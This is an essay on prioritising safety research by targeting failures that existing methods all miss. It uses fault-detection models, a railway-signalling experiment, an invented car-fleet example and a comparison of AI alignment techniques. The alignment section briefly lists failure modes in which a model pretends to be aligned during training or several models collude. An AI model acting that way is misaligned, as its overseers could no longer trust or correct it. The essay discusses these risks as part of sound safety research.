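A developer who can fund one more improvement should usually target failures that the existing methods all miss, even if one of those methods could clearly be improved. In the invented example below, a new review of the requirements prevents nearly twice as many hazardous events as halving the anomaly monitor's misses on unfamiliar input. The choice depends on how often methods fail together, which is hard to measure, so research priorities still rest largely on judgement.

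### Using the same method twice

Before releasing the car's braking program, engineers can look for faults by reading the code (checking) or by running it (testing). *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows how to divide effort between such methods. It reuses the mathematics of diverse programs, with faults in place of demands.

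Let θ_A(i) be the chance that one use of method A misses fault i. The average over all faults, E[θ_A], is the share of faults that A misses. If two engineers use A independently, the share of faults left is

E[θ_A²] = (E[θ_A])² + Var(θ_A)

The second engineer finds less than independence would predict, because the faults that the first one missed tend to be hard for A. With a different method B, the share left is

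E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The pair does better than independence if the covariance is negative. For example, half of a program's faults might be timing faults, which checkers usually miss, and the other half logic faults, which testers usually miss:

| Effort | Timing faults missed | Logic faults missed | All faults missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 90% | 10% | 50% |
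| One test | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Two checks | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| Two tests | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| One of each | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Independence would predict 25% for any pair.

Finding many faults doesn't always make a program much safer, since some faults cause failures far more often than others. To measure the effect on safety, Littlewood and colleagues weight each fault by the share of failures it causes. The same formulas then apply, provided engineers fix every fault they find.

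### Why spreading effort helps

When two methods are equally effective, a developer can know that using both is better without measuring the covariance. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ √(E[θ_A²] × E[θ_B²])

If using A twice leaves the same share of faults, M, as using B twice, the right-hand side is √(M × M) = M, so using each method once leaves at most M. It leaves less than M unless A is exactly as likely as B to miss each fault.

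The size of the benefit depends on how much the methods differ:

M − E[θ_A θ_B] = ½ E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

In the table, the two methods' miss rates differ by 0.8 on every fault, so the benefit is half of 0.8², or 32 percentage points. Littlewood and colleagues use this squared difference to measure diversity. Among equally effective methods, the developer should choose the pair that differs most by this measure.

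The result extends to more methods. With three methods and time for five uses, a developer should use two methods twice and the other once, rather than use one three times. This assumes that swapping the methods in a plan makes no difference to the developer.

The condition for two methods requires them to be equally effective when each is used twice, not just once. Suppose a check misses 40% of timing faults and 60% of logic faults, while a test misses no timing faults and every logic fault. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, a single check or a single test misses half of all faults. But two checks together miss 26%, while a check and a test together miss 30%.

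Repeating a method can also be best when it is much more effective than the alternative. If a check misses 10% of every kind of fault and a test misses 50%, two checks leave 1% of faults undetected, while one of each leaves 5%. Littlewood and colleagues suggest adjusting the effort until the methods are equally effective, for example by giving testers more time.

### Railway signalling

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained computer science students either to check code or to test it, and the final data came from 27 checkers and 36 testers. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, in each of which the experimenters had planted eight faults taken from mistakes they had seen at real signalling contractors.

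On average, checkers missed 42.6% of the faults and testers 48.3%. The researchers used the miss rates for individual faults to calculate what pairs of students would miss:

| Effort | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

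Combining one check with one test had the best predicted results on both programs, even though the covariance was slightly positive on the first. The predictions are for students working separately and are not results from actual pairs.

The methods had different weaknesses. Four of the faults involved "subroutes", the permitted directions of travel over sections of track. Checkers missed 70% of these and testers 29%. Of the other 12 faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%.

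These class averages alone predict that one of each would leave 18.8%, almost exactly the 18.9% from the full data. The prediction is this close because the two methods' misses were nearly unrelated within each class. A developer may be able to predict the value of combining methods without data on every fault, although Littlewood and colleagues call it fortunate that the classes in this experiment worked so well.

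Class averages are less reliable when one method is used repeatedly, because they hide differences in difficulty between faults in the same class. Littlewood and colleagues consider a new program in which half of the faults involve subroutes. Based on the class averages, two tests are slightly better, leaving 19.2% of faults undetected against 19.4% for one use of each method. But applying the same weights to the 16 individual faults gives 23.4% for two tests and 19.5% for one use of each method, so the mixture is still better.

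The experiment is a favourable case for combining the two methods, because both could in principle find every planted fault. If a quarter of the faults in a real program came from a wrong specification that checkers and testers both relied on, one check and one test would together miss about 39% of the faults.

### Measuring which part matters most

The two-channel formula, C + PA × PB, also shows the importance of shared failures. Reducing C, the probability of a common fault, by one in a million reduces the total by the same amount. If PB, the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, is 1 in 100, reducing PA, the complex channel's failure probability, by one in a million reduces the total by only one in 100 million.

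Reliability engineers call this sensitivity Birnbaum importance. It is the system's failure probability when a part is certain to fail, minus its failure probability when that part is certain to work. For the complex channel, this is (C + PB) − C, or PB.

Risk reduction worth is the current risk divided by the risk that would remain if the part were perfect. It can give a very different ranking. The middle columns of the table below use the earlier example, with C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻². The last column assumes better engineering has reduced both PA and PB to 10⁻⁴.

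| Quantity | Birnbaum importance | Risk reduction worth | Risk reduction worth after improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1,001 |
| PA | 0.01 | 2 | 1.001 |
| PB | 0.001 | 2 | 1.001 |

At first, halving any of the three quantities would reduce the total by the same 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the developer can choose whichever is cheapest to halve. Birnbaum importance makes C look like the clear priority even at this stage because it compares equal absolute reductions, and a reduction of one in a million is a tenth of C but only a thousandth of PA. Once the channels are better, almost all of the remaining risk comes from C, and making the complex channel perfect would reduce the total by only 0.1%.

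### Choosing between a better monitor and a new review

The same reasoning applies when there are several kinds of failure. Suppose a fleet of cars would have 100 hazardous events a year without extra protection. Each car has an anomaly monitor and a duplicate channel, and an event becomes dangerous only if both miss it. The duplicate runs the same neural network to the same specification, so it helps only with hardware faults.

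| Cause | Events | Share the monitor misses | Share the duplicate misses | Events left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar input | 50 | 0.3 | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong requirements | 30 | 0.9 | 1 | 27 |
| Hardware | 20 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | | | 42.8 |

The developer can afford one improvement:

| Improvement | Events left | Events prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the duplicate's misses on hardware faults | 42.4 | 0.4 |
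| Halve the monitor's misses on unfamiliar input | 35.3 | 7.5 |
| Add a review that catches half of the wrong requirements | 29.3 | 13.5 |

Improving the review would prevent the most events, because hardly anything else catches wrong requirements. That makes it a better target than unfamiliar input, which causes the most events, or hardware faults, which are the monitor's second-worst category.

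The calculation assumes that the protections miss events independently within each class, but this makes little difference for the review. If the review caught all three requirement errors that the monitor already catches, 30.8 events would be left, compared with 27.8 if it caught none of them. Either way, the review would leave fewer events than the better monitor.

Assuming independence across all events would be worse. The monitor misses 58% of the 100 events and the duplicate misses 81%, so if their misses were unrelated, both would miss 47 events. The correct figure is lower, at 42.8, because the two protections are strong on different causes.

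A developer can also check how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. The review remains the better choice if it catches more than 28% of the wrong requirements, or if wrong requirements cause at least 17 of the events instead of 30. But if the review costs more than 1.8 times as much as the better monitor, the monitor prevents more events per dollar spent.

The best choice changes after the first improvement. Even if a second review were as good as the first and independent of it, it would prevent another 6.75 events, while improving the monitor would prevent 7.5. A second review would probably overlook many of the same errors as the first and so prevent fewer than 6.75. The developer should therefore improve the monitor next.

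### Alignment techniques with different weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply a similar idea to general-purpose AI models. They compare seven techniques for making such models behave as people intend, and judge whether each is vulnerable to seven failure modes:

- The technique costs more than developers will pay.
- Models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
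- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Several models collude.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes out of seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | People compare the model's answers, and training favours those they prefer. | 5 |
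| AI feedback | Another AI model judges the answers, using written principles. | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty. | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. | 1, and 2 unclear |
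| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined work. | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are inexpensive and fit current training methods, but all three share five failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one of these, so Dung and Mai want more research on combining them. They argue that a technique that fails under different conditions from the others often deserves priority over a more reliable one that fails when they do.

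Their table also implies that representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure modes. But Scientist AI's main weakness is its cost, and one technique can't compensate for another's cost in the usual way. A developer who refused to pay for Scientist AI would be left with representation engineering alone.

Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail together is only 10⁻¹⁰. But if a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, that probability rises to about 1%, the same as for the single technique. The argument therefore depends on how often the techniques fail and how often they fail together, and a table of yes-or-no judgements cannot provide those numbers.

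Dung and Mai acknowledge that their judgements are uncertain. For example, they mark amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. That would raise its number of failure modes from two to four.

### An agenda for cars and robots

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out priorities that are closer to the car example. Their agenda grew out of Shonan Seminar 235, a research meeting on vehicles, drones and robots that contain learned components. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The researchers argue that improving separate safety methods will not be enough, because a failure where two parts of the system meet can invalidate a guarantee about either part. They name four challenges:

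| Challenge | Example in the car |
| --- | --- |
| Turn informal intentions into precise specifications. | Decide what "keep a safe distance" means in rain. |
| Make sure the software's description of the scene matches the world. | Notice when a pedestrian is missing from the list of nearby objects. |
| Combine evidence about components into a claim about the whole system. | Work out what a proof about the planner and a test of the detector show together. |
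| Keep that evidence valid after release. | Decide which claims to check again after an update. |

They want researchers to start with problems where a program can check the answer. A language model might propose a specification or a proof, but an independent checker would accept or reject it. Researchers would then combine such results across a whole system, and after that certify complete vehicles, including their monitors and fallbacks. Direct proofs about large foundation models would come last.

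This order gives researchers quick feedback, but a checker can confirm only what someone has specified. A proposed requirement can be consistent and still leave out a person lying in the road. Zheng and colleagues recognise this and also want other evidence and human review. They describe a system called SAFE that uses AI to turn accident reports into test scenarios. This could help find wrong requirements, because an accident may expose a situation the designers never considered.

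The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly calls for less focus on the performance of algorithms in isolation. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on an American workshop, adds that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots. The two fields may therefore need different priorities.

Zheng and colleagues give a sensible order of work but don't estimate how much risk each step would remove or what it would cost. They also warn against reducing proofs, test results and field data to a single confidence score. This is good advice for judging whether a system is safe, but a funder choosing between a monitor and a review needs at least a rough estimate of what each would prevent.

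### Asking experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security, mainly for large language models. The specialists scored importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored tractability by whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Both scales run from 1 to 5, and the researchers ranked areas by the product of the two average scores.

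| Area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Experts rating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Measuring a model's uncertainty | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust designs | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Robustness to deliberate small changes in input | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

Monitoring ranks far above formal verification, but this is weak evidence about cars. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 of the original 105 areas because they had too few ratings. The dropped areas included robotics safety and the robustness of vision systems, the two most relevant to an obstacle detector. The top-ranked area overall, forecasting new capabilities, had only three ratings for importance. Experts disagreed most about verifiable and robust designs, so the average of 3.92 combines strong support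 with strong opposition.

Like risk reduction worth, the importance question is about what a complete solution would achieve, but a $10 million grant will rarely buy a complete solution. Experts also rated each area by itself, so the ranking doesn't show whether two highly ranked areas would prevent the same failures. A funder who paid for the top ten could end up with several ways of catching the same problem.

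The tractability scores may be out of date, because the survey closed in March 2025 and Vibecheck showed that coding agents can now write competitive verifiers. If verifiers keep getting cheaper to build, $10 million will buy more progress in formal verification than the experts assumed.

Surveys can estimate how likely each risk is, which corresponds to the numbers of events in the car example. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about 24 risks, and they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for every one, even with pragmatic efforts to reduce it. To choose a method, a funder also needs to know what share of each risk existing protections miss.

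### The case for one strong method

Dung and Mai reject the search for a single, extremely dependable technique, which they call the "unitary model", because no known technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe on its own. But there are good reasons to concentrate research on one method for a while.

Some methods are worth little until they are nearly complete. If a proof tool takes four years to build and cannot handle the car's network before then, two years of funding may produce nothing usable. Splitting the money between two such tools could leave the developer with neither. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument doesn't cover this case, because it compares finished uses of working methods.

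Concentrating on one method also makes sense when it is much better than the others, as in the example where two checks did better than a check and a test. A combination is also harder to assess, because the developer has to show how often its parts fail together. For the warehouse robot, whose gate logic has only four cases, a complete proof is probably a better use of effort than three partial protections.

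These reasons are weaker for a car in a city. A stronger proof about the braking program does not protect a pedestrian whom the sensors miss or the requirements leave out. A large funder can also support several long projects at once, while each team concentrates on one method.

### When a small trial should come first

Feedback is much faster for some methods than others. An engineer can rerun a proof in seconds and often measure a monitor's false alarm rate in a day of driving. A wrong requirement may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep improving what they can measure quickly, even if the largest remaining risk is elsewhere.

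Shared misses are especially slow to measure because they are rare. If two methods each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, we should expect both to miss the same fault 1% of the time. By the 3/p rule, showing that the true rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted faults, each caught by at least one method. The railway experiment had only 16 planted faults. Developers can estimate the rate with much less data by sorting faults into a few classes, but only if the methods' misses are nearly unrelated within each class, which they should test before relying on the estimate.

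A small trial can still improve the decision. In the fleet example, suppose the developer thinks the review is equally likely to catch 50% or 10% of the wrong requirements. It would then prevent either 13.5 events or 2.7, an average of 8.1, which is slightly more than the 7.5 from improving the monitor. If the developer could first find out which rate is correct, the average would rise to 10.5, because the developer would choose the review only if it caught 50% and would otherwise improve the monitor.

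To estimate how many mistakes its reviews catch, the developer could plant 20 in a copy of the requirements and ask the reviewers to find them. A review that catches half of such mistakes has a 98% chance of finding at least six, while one that catches a tenth has a 1% chance. The trial might take a few days. The planted mistakes should come from real accidents where possible, because the developer's own engineers would probably invent mistakes they would have noticed anyway.
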